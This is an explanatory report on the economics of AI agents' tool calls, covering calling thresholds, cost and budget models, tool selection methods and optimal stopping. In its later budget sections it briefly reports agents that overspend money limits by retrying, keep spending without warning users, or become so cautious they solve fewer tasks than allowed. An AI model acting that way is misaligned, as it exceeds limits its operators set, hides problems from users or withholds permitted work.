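An agent can't observe its own knowledge boundary, so it has to estimate its chance of completing the task unaided. It carries on reasoning if the estimate is at least a threshold, α, and calls a tool if it is lower. Wang and colleagues don't give α a value, but let it vary with an agent's tolerance for risk, preference for efficiency and working conditions. The estimate can change during a task. For example, an agent that has looked up an exchange rate can then convert ten prices without help.

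Each task requires a minimum amount of what Wang and colleagues call epistemic effort, the work of resolving whatever the agent doesn't yet know. The agent can shift this effort between reasoning and tools, but it can't reduce the total below that minimum.

An agent that keeps using tools for tasks it could do alone wastes time and won't get better at doing them without tools.

Wang and colleagues say their criterion is most appropriate when the main concern is developing an agent's intelligence, and less so when it is speed or optimal control. They present it as a complement to decision theory. But the same call can be right under one approach and wrong under the other, and then the agent has to follow one of them.

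### The threshold that expected utility implies

The calling rule also gives a threshold for the agent's chance of being right alone. Write p for that chance, q for its chance of being right with the tool, R for the worth of a right answer and c for the extra cost of the call in the same units. Rearranging the rule, (q − p) × R > c, gives:

p < q − c/R

The agent should call when its own chance of being right is below the tool's success probability minus the cost over the reward. Here "the tool's success probability" means how often the agent ends up right after calling, which includes any mistakes it makes in reading the result. The threshold moves with all three quantities:

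| Case | Chance right with tool (q) | Cost (c) | Worth of a right answer (R) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Question matters less | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Call is expensive | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Tool is better | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Tool is poor | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.35 |

An agent with a 0.70 chance of being right should call the tool in the basic example and in the case with a better tool. It should answer alone in the other three cases. If its α is fixed at 0.80, it will call the tool in all five.

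When calls are free, the threshold is q, so the agent should call the tool only when doing so improves its accuracy. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the interpreter stopped helping Qwen3-8B at an unaided accuracy of about 0.8. Above that, the model did worse with the interpreter than without it.

A fixed α gives the right decision every time if the tool's quality, the cost and the stakes are constant and α equals q − c/R. If they vary, it can be right only by luck or because they vary in a convenient pattern. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, identify that pattern for a closely related problem, in which a classifier can pass a hard case to a second one that uses more computation. They prove that it is best to pass a case on when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost, which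 is the calling rule with R set to 1. A threshold on the first classifier's confidence does equally well if ranking the cases by that confidence also ranks them by how much the second classifier would help.

This can happen even when the tool's quality varies. Suppose a tool corrects half of an agent's mistakes and never makes a right answer wrong, so that q = 0.5 + 0.5p. The tool is more accurate on questions the agent finds easier, but the gain, 0.5 − 0.5p, still shrinks as p rises. With a cost of 0.05 and a right answer worth 1, the agent should call whenever p is below 0.90, so a fixed α of 0.90 is exactly right.

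With a specialist tool, however, an agent's confidence may not be enough to decide when to call. Suppose an agent has a 0.60 chance of being right on both legal and medical questions, and a legal database would raise this to 0.95 for legal questions but lower it to 0.50 for medical ones. The agent should call the database for legal questions but not for medical ones, and no confidence threshold can produce both decisions. Jitkrittum and colleagues confirm that relying on confidence alone can work badly with specialists. They get better results by training a small model to predict the difference between the two classifiers.

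When an agent uses the wrong threshold, each resulting wrong decision loses R times the distance between p and the correct threshold. An agent with an α of 0.80 instead of 0.82 will lose very little, because it errs only on questions where calling and not calling are almost equally good. A poor α causes serious losses when the stakes are high or the tool is much better or worse than usual.

### A reliable agent and a costly error

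Suppose an agent fills in customs forms and gets the tariff code right 95% of the time from memory. Checking an official database costs $1 and raises its accuracy to 99.9%. A wrong code leads to a $10,000 fine.

Without the database, the agent's expected loss is $500 per form (0.05 × $10,000). With it, the expected loss is $11, which is $10 in fines plus the $1 fee. Over 1,000 forms, checking every time reduces the number of fines from about 50 to about 1. The agent is right 95% of the time, which is below the threshold of 0.999 − 1/10,000 = 0.9989, so it should check. Under Wang and colleagues' rule with α = 0.90, however, it would not. Checking raises accuracy by 0.049, close to the maximum possible gain of 0.05, and reduces expected fines by $490 per form.

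Wang and colleagues could reply that 95% isn't reliable enough when a mistake costs $10,000. They allow α to reflect tolerance for risk, so a developer could set it at 0.99, and the call would become necessary. This is a fair reading of their rule, but to set α correctly, the developer has to know how accurate the tool is, what it costs and how much a mistake costs. The agent shouldn't consult a database that is right only 94% of the time, however large the fine, or one that costs $600 a check. With the best α, their rule becomes the calling rule, and whether a call is "necessary" would depend on the price of the database as well as on what the agent can do.

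### When the tool would fail too

Now suppose a user asks for a company's unpublished sales figures. The agent has a 0.10 chance of correctly guessing which of several ranges they fall in. It can use a public search engine, but the engine doesn't have the figures, so the agent's chance would still be 0.10 after a search. A right answer is worth 1 and the search costs 0.05.

The agent's chance of answering correctly on its own is far below any sensible α, so under Wang and colleagues' rule it should search. But the calling rule's threshold is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the agent's chance is above this, so it shouldn't search. Over 1,000 such questions, searching every time would waste 50 units of value.

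The knowledge boundary doesn't remove the problem. The company's database contains the figures, so the task is solvable in principle with suitable outside help, even though this agent's only tool is useless. If nobody could find the figures, the task would be unsolvable, and Wang and colleagues wouldn't class it as one that calls for a tool.

They give a better defence elsewhere in their paper, where they say that reasoning and tools are each justified only so far as they can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Under that principle, the agent would not search. But to apply it, the agent has to estimate what the search is likely to return, and the threshold rule doesn't include that estimate. The rule is therefore incomplete here, but the idea behind it isn't wrong.

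The calling rule also needs a third option, saying "I don't know", because the two options in its simplest form are both poor. If "I don't know" is worth 0.20 to the user and a wrong answer is worth nothing, the agent should admit it doesn't know instead of guessing, which has an expected value of 0.10.

Need is more practical to estimate than gain because the agent does not have to predict what a tool will return. Wu and colleagues also found need easier than gain to predict from a model's internal activity. If an agent has one dependable tool and its tasks are of similar importance, calling the tool whenever its confidence falls below a threshold may be a good substitute for the full calculation.

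### Can effort only be moved?

Wang and colleagues don't rest their rule on cost or speed. They say it is right because it respects the minimum effort that each task requires. They define this minimum as the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the total effort over every policy that succeeds:

E* = infimum over successful policies of (effort by reasoning + effort through tools)

It follows that no successful policy uses less effort than E*, but a similar statement would be true of any quantity with a minimum. The definition doesn't show that every successful policy uses the same total effort, or that saving an hour of reasoning requires an equal amount of effort elsewhere. Similarly, no flight from London to New York costs less than the lowest fare, but a traveller can't infer from this whether fares vary, or whether flying direct costs more than changing planes.

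Some tools seem to reduce the total work. Wu and colleagues ask models to square 4,834,314,033,913. The usual method on paper takes 169 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions, while an agent with a calculator writes only one short request. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that code tools allow strategies that would otherwise be impossible or impractically long to write out. Liu and colleagues note that Kirsh and Maglio's epistemic actions also include ones that reduce the mental work of using information already in view, as sorting a table does.

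One reply is that the effort has moved into the calculator, which still has to do the multiplication. But if epistemic effort includes the calculator's work, it is unclear why the agent should care about the total, because that work takes very few resources. Wang and colleagues say that effort isn't a measure of cost, but they don't say how to measure cost.

A narrower version of the claim is sound. If a task depends on a fact that the agent doesn't have and can't work out, such as today's weather, reasoning can't replace looking it up. This explains why some calls are necessary, but not why unnecessary ones are wrong. Even if effort could only be moved between reasoning and tools, that alone would give an agent no reason to prefer reasoning. The preference has to come from either the cost of calls, which the calling rule already counts, or the claim about stagnation.

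### Does delegating stunt an agent's ability?

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In most deployed agents, the weights stay fixed while the agent works. Such an agent's ability to multiply stays the same whether or not it uses a calculator, so stagnation is irrelevant to whether it should make a particular call.

The claim is about training, and Wang and colleagues defend it with an argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a reliable tool is a safe way to earn it. The model rarely has to work out the answer itself, so training does little to improve its reasoning. The model can also come to use tools more. Chen and colleagues tracked questions that a model answered correctly early in training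 with two or fewer tool calls. Later in training, it made considerably more calls on the same questions, and it had begun to get some of them wrong because of misleading search results.

The evidence on unaided ability is more mixed. Kumar and colleagues trained models to use tools, then tested them without tools. The larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 74.2 to 74.3, and its score on school arithmetic went from 91.6 to 91.4. The smaller model's scores were equally stable. Learning to use tools didn't damage these abilities, but flat scores are still consistent with stagnation, which means failing to improve. The training also discouraged needless calls, so the study is a weak test of what happens when a model makes too many.

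Experiments with models that read images, where a tool might enlarge part of a picture, provide more direct evidence. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates improvements in what a model can do alone from improvements due to the tool. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this earlier paper attributes more than 70% of the total improvement to gains in the model's unaided ability. The models got better at working alone while they had a tool available, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that tools hold back learning.

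Cui and colleagues also compared training with and without tools, starting from the same model and using the same data. The models with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak score (0.76 against 0.72), but then declined, while the models without tools kept improving. To see whether the first group had absorbed what the tools did, Cui and colleagues took questions that a tool could help the original model answer. They counted those that a model trained with tools could now answer alone and a model trained without them could not. The result depended on what the tool had supplied:

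- When the necessary detail was already in the image as the model received it, and the tool only helped the model find or read it, the share rose to about 19% and then fell to 14%.
- When the detail was too fine to survive the model's processing of the image, the share stayed at about 2%.

So a model can learn to do some of a tool's work, but it can't learn to supply information it never receives. Cui and colleagues conclude that ordinary training with tools only partially and unreliably teaches models to work without them. They get better results by withdrawing the tools gradually and rewarding the model for predicting what each tool would have returned. These results partly support Wang and colleagues, because rewarding correct answers alone doesn't reliably build unaided ability. But the method starts with many tool calls, including some that a strict rule of necessity might discourage.

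A developer who wants a model to practise can add v, the value of the practice the model would miss by calling, to the cost of the call. The threshold then becomes q − (c + v)/R. In the basic example, setting v at 0.12 lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.68, so an agent with a 0.70 chance of being right should try the question alone during training. Once the model is in use and its weights no longer change, v is normally zero and the threshold returns to 0.80. If the developer plans to train a later model on records of this one's work, v could stay above zero, but a user who needs a right answer today might not accept the greater risk of a wrong one.

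## Costs, prices and limited budgets

So far, this report has treated the cost of a call as a single number, such as the 0.05 in the basic example. That number has to cover things such as money, time and the risk of a data leak. Developers can also charge an agent for its calls in different ways, and their choice affects which calls the agent should make.

### What a call costs

Many tools charge a fee. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists typical prices from July 2026, including $14 per 1,000 queries for the search service Google offers with its Gemini models.

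Each call also makes the model process the whole conversation again in a new turn. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) finds that, among runs with conversations of similar length, extra tool calls raise the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 26. Each result lengthens the conversation, so the total text processed can grow with the square of the number of calls. For example, an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 with each call will process 220,000 tokens in a task with 10 calls and 630,000 in a task with 20. Providers charge less for text they have stored from an earlier turn, which lowers the bill, but the bill can still grow in the same way.

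An early call therefore costs more than a late one. In the 20-call task, the model processes the first result in 20 later turns (40,000 tokens) and the last result in one (2,000 tokens). *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that an unhelpful call adds cost and delay to every remaining turn.

A long conversation full of irrelevant results can also make the model less accurate. The developer should count only the harm to later tasks in the same conversation as a cost, because any harm to the current answer already reduces the gain from the call.

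Finally, a query can reveal private information to whoever runs the tool. The expected cost is the probability of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do. Here is how these costs might add up for one search:

| Cost | Amount | Cents |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $14 per 1,000 searches | 1.4 |
| Tokens | 4,000 at $1 per million | 0.4 |
| Delay | 4 seconds at $1.80 an hour | 0.2 |
| Exposure of data | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $5,000 loss | 0.5 |
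| Total | | 2.5 |

The cost weight λ converts this total into units of task value. If a right answer is worth 1 unit and the developer would pay $0.50 for it, λ is 2 per dollar and the search costs 0.05 units. If the developer would pay $5, λ is 0.2 per dollar and the same search costs 0.005 units.

The fee and the tokens appear on a bill, but someone has to estimate the other amounts and decide whether a user's wait should count as much as a developer's money. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) avoids this by adding up only tokens and fees. The total is easy to check, but it is the same for a slow tool as for a fast one at the same price.

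### Subtracting, discounting and limiting

If a right answer is worth 1 and a tool call costs c, the agent should call when q − p is greater than c, where p is its chance of being right alone and q is its chance with the tool.

Another method is to discount the reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) multiplies the value of a right answer by a number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, if the agent searched before answering. The agent should then search when γq is greater than p, where q is the probability of a right answer with a search and p is the probability without one.

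Subtracting a cost of 0.1 and multiplying by a discount of 0.9 can lead to opposite decisions, even though both reduce a reward of 1 to 0.9. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an agent has a 0.10 chance of being right alone and a 0.18 chance with the tool. If the cost is subtracted, the agent shouldn't call the tool, because the gain of 0.08 is less than 0.1. If the discount is applied, it should, because calling is worth 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162, which is more than 0.10.

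The reason is that the agent pays a subtracted cost whether or not it succeeds, and loses a discount only when it succeeds. Rearranging γq > p gives:

q − p > (1 − γ) × q

Discounting therefore has the same effect as subtracting a cost of (1 − γ)q, which falls as the chance of success falls. Here it is only 0.018.

| Right alone | Right with tool | Gain | Expected cost of the discount | Subtract 0.1 | Discount by 0.9 |
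|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Don't call | Call |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.018 | Don't call | Call |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.085 | Call | Call |
| 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.097 | Don't call | Don't call |

Subtraction models fees and tokens better than a discount does, because providers charge for failed searches too. A discount makes sense when a right answer loses value over time and a wrong one is always worth nothing. If a developer uses a discount to represent fees, the agent will spend too much on nearly hopeless tasks. In the first row, under a discount, the agent should call the tool for any γ above zero.

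The third method is a hard limit, which allows the agent K calls or a fixed sum of money. Nothing is subtracted for calls within the limit, so the agent should make any call with a positive gain unless it might need the allowance for something else. Wu, Gong and colleagues combine a limit with a subtracted cost, which gives the agent a reason to save even when it has money left.

Developers also have to decide how to score an agent that exceeds its limit. Wu, Gong and colleagues assign overspending a utility of minus infinity, so the agent should reject every plan that has any chance of overspending. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward to an agent that overspends. This makes overspending exactly as bad as a wrong answer, so an agent that is certain to fail within the limit loses nothing by exceeding it.

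If the budget is a hard limit, software outside the model has to enforce it before each call. *Token Budgets* (2026) reports a test of a system that received the price of each call only after it had finished. The system could block the next call but not the one that broke the limit, and the average overspend equalled the price of that call.

### The price implied by a budget

Suppose an agent has five questions, and calling a tool would produce gains of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.10 on them. Every call costs the same, and the agent can make two. It should use both calls on the first two questions, one each, for a total gain of 0.65.

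If calls have equal costs and don't affect one another, an agent that can make at most K calls should make the K with the largest positive gains, or all those with positive gains if there are fewer than K. The agent could improve any other selection by replacing a call with one that has a larger gain, dropping a harmful call, or adding a useful one.

A developer could get the same result without a limit, by charging the agent 0.20 per call and letting it follow the calling rule. Any price between 0.15 and 0.25 would lead it to make the same two calls:

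| Calls allowed | Total gain | Prices that produce the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.85 (one call unused) | 0 to 0.05 |

Economists call this a shadow price, and it gives a developer a second way to set λ. If each call costs $0.10 and the budget implies a shadow price of 0.20 per call, then λ is 2 per dollar. The developer doesn't have to decide what a right answer is worth in money.

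The implied price can also show that a budget is the wrong size. With two calls allowed, a third would gain 0.15. If the true cost of a call is 0.05, the developer should raise the limit to three. A fourth call would gain only 0.05 and just break even.

A price is especially useful when questions arrive one at a time. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models a total of $10,000 for 500 questions and varied the price of a search. At $100 per search, an agent can afford to search for one question in five. It can't rank the gains from searching on all 500 questions in advance, but if about a fifth of similar past questions had gains above 0.22, it can search whenever it expects a gain of more than 0.22. It should raise this threshold if it is spending too fast and lower it if it is spending too slowly.

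When calls have different costs, the natural approach is to rank them by gain per unit of cost. This can fail. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three possible calls:

| Call | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 6 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 5 | 0.10 |

An agent that ranks by the last column will choose A first. It then has 4 left, which isn't enough for B or C, so its total gain is 0.66. If it had chosen B and C, it would have spent the whole budget and gained 1.00.

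The agent can't always find the best choice by using a single price either. If the price per unit of cost is below 0.10, all three calls are worth making. Between 0.10 and 0.11, only A is, and above 0.11, none are. Computer scientists call choosing the best set of calls within a budget a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

The ranking fails here because each call uses half the budget or more. If the budget is 1,000 and there are 100 calls like A and 200 like B, the ranking selects all 100 of the first kind and 80 of the second, for a total gain of 106, and no other selection does better. Ranking by gain per unit of cost therefore works well for allocating a company's monthly search budget, but it is risky when an agent's budget covers only two or three calls.

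Both methods also assume that the gains from separate calls add up. Liu, Tian and colleagues argue that this is often false for tools, because much of a call's value comes from the later calls it makes possible. A search that finds the name of the right database produces no gain if the agent has too little budget left to query it.

### Choosing tools before a task begins

Developers face a similar problem when they decide which tools to give an agent before it starts work. Each tool takes up space in the conversation and may expose more data, but the agent may fail without a tool it needs. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how many of the top-ranked tools to provide when a system has already ranked them by relevance.

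They define the payoff from giving the agent a set of tools A as:

U(A) = v(A) − λ × (total cost of the tools in A)

In the main version, v(A) is 1 if the set A contains every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues also test a partial-credit version, in which v(A) is the share of the required tools that are in A.

Write V for the expected task value of the tools chosen so far, V′ for the expected value after adding the next tool, and c for that tool's cost. If the only alternatives are to stop now or to add one more tool and then stop, the system should add it when:

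(V′ − V) / c ≥ λ

This is the calling rule with both sides divided by the cost. In the main version, V′ − V is the probability that the next tool completes the required set, which may be much lower than the probability that the tool is relevant. For example, if a refund requires both a customer lookup and an order lookup, either lookup alone is worth nothing.

The rule can therefore stop too early. If each lookup costs 1 and λ is 0.12, the payoff is 0 with no tools, −0.12 with one and 0.76 with both. A system that evaluates only the next tool would provide neither. Feng and colleagues avoid this in training by comparing the payoff from stopping now with the best payoff available later in the list.

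They also prove that relevance scores alone can't always produce the best selection. In their example, λ is 0.3 and the values of the tools add up. The first tool has a value of 0.8 and costs 4, and the second has a value of 0.5 and costs 1. The payoffs are:

- First tool: 0.8 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.4
- Second tool: 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2
- Both: −0.2
- Neither: 0

The best choice is the second tool alone. But a system that selects tools by score can't include the second without the first, because the first has the higher score. The same problem occurs whenever one tool has a higher value than another but a lower value per unit of cost, and λ lies between the two ratios. A simple score cut-off works if all tools cost the same and the scores rank them correctly.

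Feng and colleagues' method, CAM-DF, can't make the best choice in this example either, because it must take tools in ranked order. When they ranked tools by score per unit of cost instead, results on their main benchmark usually didn't differ significantly, and were worse when costs were high and varied most.

CAM-DF is a small statistical model that learns from past tasks when to stop. For each point in the list, Feng and colleagues calculate the gap between the payoff from stopping there and the best payoff further down. The sign of the gap is the correct decision, and its size is what a mistake would lose. Suppose a task requires the first three tools on the list, each tool costs 1 and λ is 0.12:

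| Tools provided | Payoff | Best payoff further down | Correct decision | Loss from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.64 | Continue | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.52 | Stop | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.40 | Stop | 0.12 |

Training weights the mistake of stopping at two tools about seven times as heavily as the mistake of continuing past three. Feng and colleagues prove that the weighted mistakes add up to exactly the payoff lost on the task. For example, a system that stops at five tools makes two mistakes of 0.12 each, so its payoff is 0.40 instead of 0.64. When they removed the weights, the payoff on their main benchmark fell by 0.07 to 0.08 at a λ of 0.05, where missing a tool is much worse than including an extra one. At a λ of 0.12, the drop was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

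They evaluated the method on 1,343 tasks from five areas of work. The main benchmark contains 67 customer service tasks for an online shop, with seven tools for looking things up. With λ at 0.12, the average payoffs were:

| Method | Equal costs | Unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tools for every task | 0.277 | 0.219 |
| Stop when the set is probably sufficient | 0.352 | 0.281 |
| Cut-off on score | 0.376 | 0.302 |
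| Cut-off on score per unit of cost | 0.376 | 0.293 |
| CAM-DF | 0.400 | 0.331 |
| Best possible stopping point | 0.513 | 0.450 |

CAM-DF clearly beat the first two methods, but its lead over the two cut-offs could be due to chance. On 639 office tasks, it beat the score-per-unit-cost cut-off by 0.014 when costs were unequal and did no better when they were equal. On 28 airline tasks, that cut-off had the highest average. CAM-DF's extra complexity therefore seems most worthwhile when tools differ in price and the price matters a lot.

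Feng and colleagues then ran an agent on the 67 shop tasks with the tools CAM-DF had selected, an average of 4.4 lookup tools instead of seven. The agent completed 45 tasks with the selected tools and 39 with all seven. When a different model played the customer, it completed 42 with the selected tools and 44 with all seven. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss. Removing one required tool from each task reduced the number completed to 16 with the first customer model and 14 with the second.

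The method gave the agent fewer tools to choose from, but the agent still made about seven calls per task, as it did with the full set. A smaller selection can save context and limit exposure, but it doesn't reduce the total spent on per-call fees if the number of calls stays the same.

The method also needs accurate labels showing which tools past tasks required. When Feng and colleagues randomly changed 10% of these labels, the cut-off on score per unit of cost did better than the method. They chose the shop's tool costs themselves, so the payoffs don't show how much money a real business would save.

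### Whether agents respond to prices

A developer could instead give the model the prices and let it choose the tools. Feng and colleagues tried this with the model that had produced their relevance scores. It selected every required tool in only 39% of tasks with equal costs and 31% with unequal costs. Its payoff was 0.024 in the first case and −0.121 in the second, which is worse than providing no tools.

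Models do better when they only have to find the cheapest way to do something. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on travel planning. Each step has its own tool, priced between 15 and 25, and combined tools carry out several consecutive steps for slightly more or less than the sum of the separate prices. If every run of consecutive steps except the whole task has a combined tool, an agent has 15 possible routes for a five-step task and 127 for an eight-step one.

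GPT-5 found the cheapest route in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 83.7% to 35.2%. Both completed more than 90% of the tasks, so completion rates alone would not have shown the difference. When Liu, Qian and colleagues changed the prices partway through a task without notice, GPT-5's score fell by about 20 points, and in the hardest version it found the cheapest route only 34.9% of the time.

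This measure is strict because a route that costs slightly too much counts as a failure. Models did better when prices differed more, so cost had some effect on their choices. They also did better when they listed more of the routes before choosing, and newer models may be able to search more of them. But all the routes in *CostBench* lead to the same result, so the agent never has to judge whether a call is worth its price.

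Ding and colleagues tested that judgment with 1,000 factual questions and a discount that varied from question to question. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 22.6% correctly when it never searched and 57.8% when it always did. The discounts were steep enough that never searching earned a slightly higher average reward (0.226 against 0.213). Without step-by-step reasoning, the model searched for 97.7% of the questions, almost regardless of the discount. With reasoning, it searched for 61.4% and earned 0.283. When the researchers also gave it its probability of being right without searching, it responded more to the discount and earned 0.293. The lack of that estimate seems to have been part of its difficulty, although the improvement in reward was small.

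The way a developer presents the task can also affect how a model responds to price. *AllocBench* (2026) charges a model for each tool it builds. In a check on one model, Claude Haiku, the best policy in hindsight built 3.00 tools per run when they were free and 0.04 at the highest price. Haiku became more selective as the price rose under one version of the instructions, but spent its entire budget at every price under another.

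Models respond more readily to the prices of what they buy for users than to their own tool budgets. *PriceBench* (2026) measures how the price of a booking affects a model's choice between options. Apart from two small models that ignored price, every model that engaged with the task preferred cheaper options. GPT-5.4 was among those that became steadily less likely to choose an option as its price rose, yet it hardly responded to its own tool budget in *EcoAgent-Bench*.

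### Whether agents use their budgets well

In that benchmark, a keyword search costs 18 units, a web search 70, a deep research tool 260 and a question to a person 520. Wu, Gong and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 115 questions that it could answer only with deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units per question. With a budget of 202 units, which was too small for deep research, the model never tried to use it. Across all 115 questions, it used deep research once with a budget of 370 and three times with a budget of 644. In most attempts, it didn't call any tools.

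Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake and spent more than it needed to because it had a larger budget. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, it used deep research 1.4% of the time with a budget of 90 or 240 units, and 19.4% of the time with 480.

An average score can hide whether an agent spends too much or too little. One scripted agent had access to the answers and always used the expensive option. It succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks in the benchmark but only 12.2% of those designed to reward saving. Developers therefore need to test an agent both on tasks where it should spend and on tasks where it shouldn't.

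Agents may also leave a budget unused because nobody tells them how much remains. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. They added a Budget Tracker, which gives the model some advice on spending at the start and then, after every result, the number of calls it has used and has left. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were:

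| Agent | Limit for each tool | Searches per question | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tracker | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Without the tracker | 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Without the tracker | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With the tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than one search per question. With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent was about as accurate as it had been with a limit of 100, and it cost 31% less.

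The cost weight helps compare these options. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 without the tracker adds 2.3 points of accuracy for 4.7 cents, which is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than about $2.04. Adding the tracker at a limit of 10 gains 2.5 points for 1.6 cents, which is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than $0.64.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which plans its searches around the remaining budget and checks each proposed answer. With a limit of 100 calls to each tool, it reached 24.6%. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass the check reached 18.7%, so a good part of the improvement came from using the rest of the budget on new attempts. Spending the whole budget makes sense under a hard limit, because unused calls have no value. If the developer pays for each call, further attempts make sense only when the expected improvement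 is worth the price.

Other agents have trouble stopping. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict during a task how much more they would need to spend. Their predictions were consistently too optimistic, and the models kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish instead of warning the user. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at these predictions, with a correlation of about 0.35.

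Liu, Tian and colleagues found that strong models often exceeded a money limit even when they received an update after every call, mainly because they kept retrying calls that had failed. More advanced reasoning models stayed within the limit, but became so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed. To prevent both problems, Liu, Tian and colleagues added a filter that simulates the rest of the agent's plan. It allows for retries by dividing the price of each call by its chance of success, so a $2 call that works half the time counts as $4. If the plan looks too expensive, the filter blocks the next call and shows the agent why. The filter kept spending within the limit, and agents using it solved substantially more tasks than with the alternatives tested.

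Training may explain some of this behaviour. As *CARE-PO* notes, rewarding a model only for right answers encourages extra calls, because it in effect sets λ to zero. Adding a penalty for calls can cause the opposite problem. In one of the paper's comparisons, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making no calls. One possible reason is that a model gains little from a tool until it has learned to use it well, so even a modest penalty can exceed the early gain. A model that then stops calling the tool never gets the practice that would make the calls worth the penalty.

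## Several calls in a row and when to stop

The calling rule compares answering now with making one call and then answering. Most agents can make several calls and choose each one after reading the earlier results. An agent follows a myopic rule if it applies the calling rule to each call as if it were the last. The myopic rule is easy to apply and often works, but the agent may stop before a series of calls that would have been well worth making.

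### Calls that are only useful together

Suppose an agent has to say whether two hidden bits match. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other one is. Looking up a bit lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and a right answer raises it by 1.

If the agent looks up one bit and finds a 1, the other is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent is no closer to an answer. If it looks up both, it is certain to be right:

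| Bits looked up | Chance of being right | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Under the myopic rule, the agent compares only the first two rows, so it guesses. It gives up the 0.3 it could have gained by making both calls, or about 300 units over 1,000 such questions.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the same pair of bits as a standard example of evidence that is informative only in combination. *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) calls two signals complements if, in every decision problem, having one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Its example of complements is an enemy's encrypted message and the code needed to read it. Two advisers who rely on the same sources are substitutes, because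 after hearing one there is no point in asking the other. Many pairs of signals are neither, because the effect of one on the other's value depends on the decision.

Fallible tools can also be worth more together than separately. An agent that is 90% sure of A gains nothing from one report by an 85% accurate tool. Suppose a second tool is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. If both tools report B, the probability of A falls to about 0.22 and the agent should switch to B. Using both tools raises the agent's chance of being right from 0.90 to 0.952.

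If each call costs 0.02, committing to both in advance gives a net gain of 0.012. The agent does better if it calls the second tool only when the first returns B, which happens 22% of the time. This lowers the expected cost to about 0.024 and raises the net gain to about 0.028. The first call is worth making only because the agent can follow it with a second.

Medical researchers met this problem when they built programs to recommend diagnostic tests. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) point out that the myopic procedure assumes the doctor will act straight after each test, but contradicts this by repeating the calculation once the result is in. They also cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which myopic test selection did not noticeably reduce accuracy. So the procedure can work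 well in practice, at least when tests are informative on their own.

### Optimal stopping

The mathematical theory of when to stop gathering observations is called optimal stopping. According to Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, it grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on statistical tests that can end as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In a typical problem, someone selling a house gets one offer a day, each day of waiting costs money, and the seller has to decide when to accept.

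If there is a last day, the seller can solve the problem by backward induction. The seller has to stop then, so the value of each possible situation on that day is known. On the day before, the seller compares stopping with the average value of the last day, and the same comparison is repeated for each earlier day back to the present. The calling rule covers only the final step of this calculation.

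Ferguson's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that the myopic rule can stop too early but not too late. If making one more observation and then stopping is better than stopping now, continuing is right, because at least one plan that continues beats stopping. An agent can therefore trust a myopic calculation that favours another call, but it should look more than one call ahead before accepting one that favours stopping.

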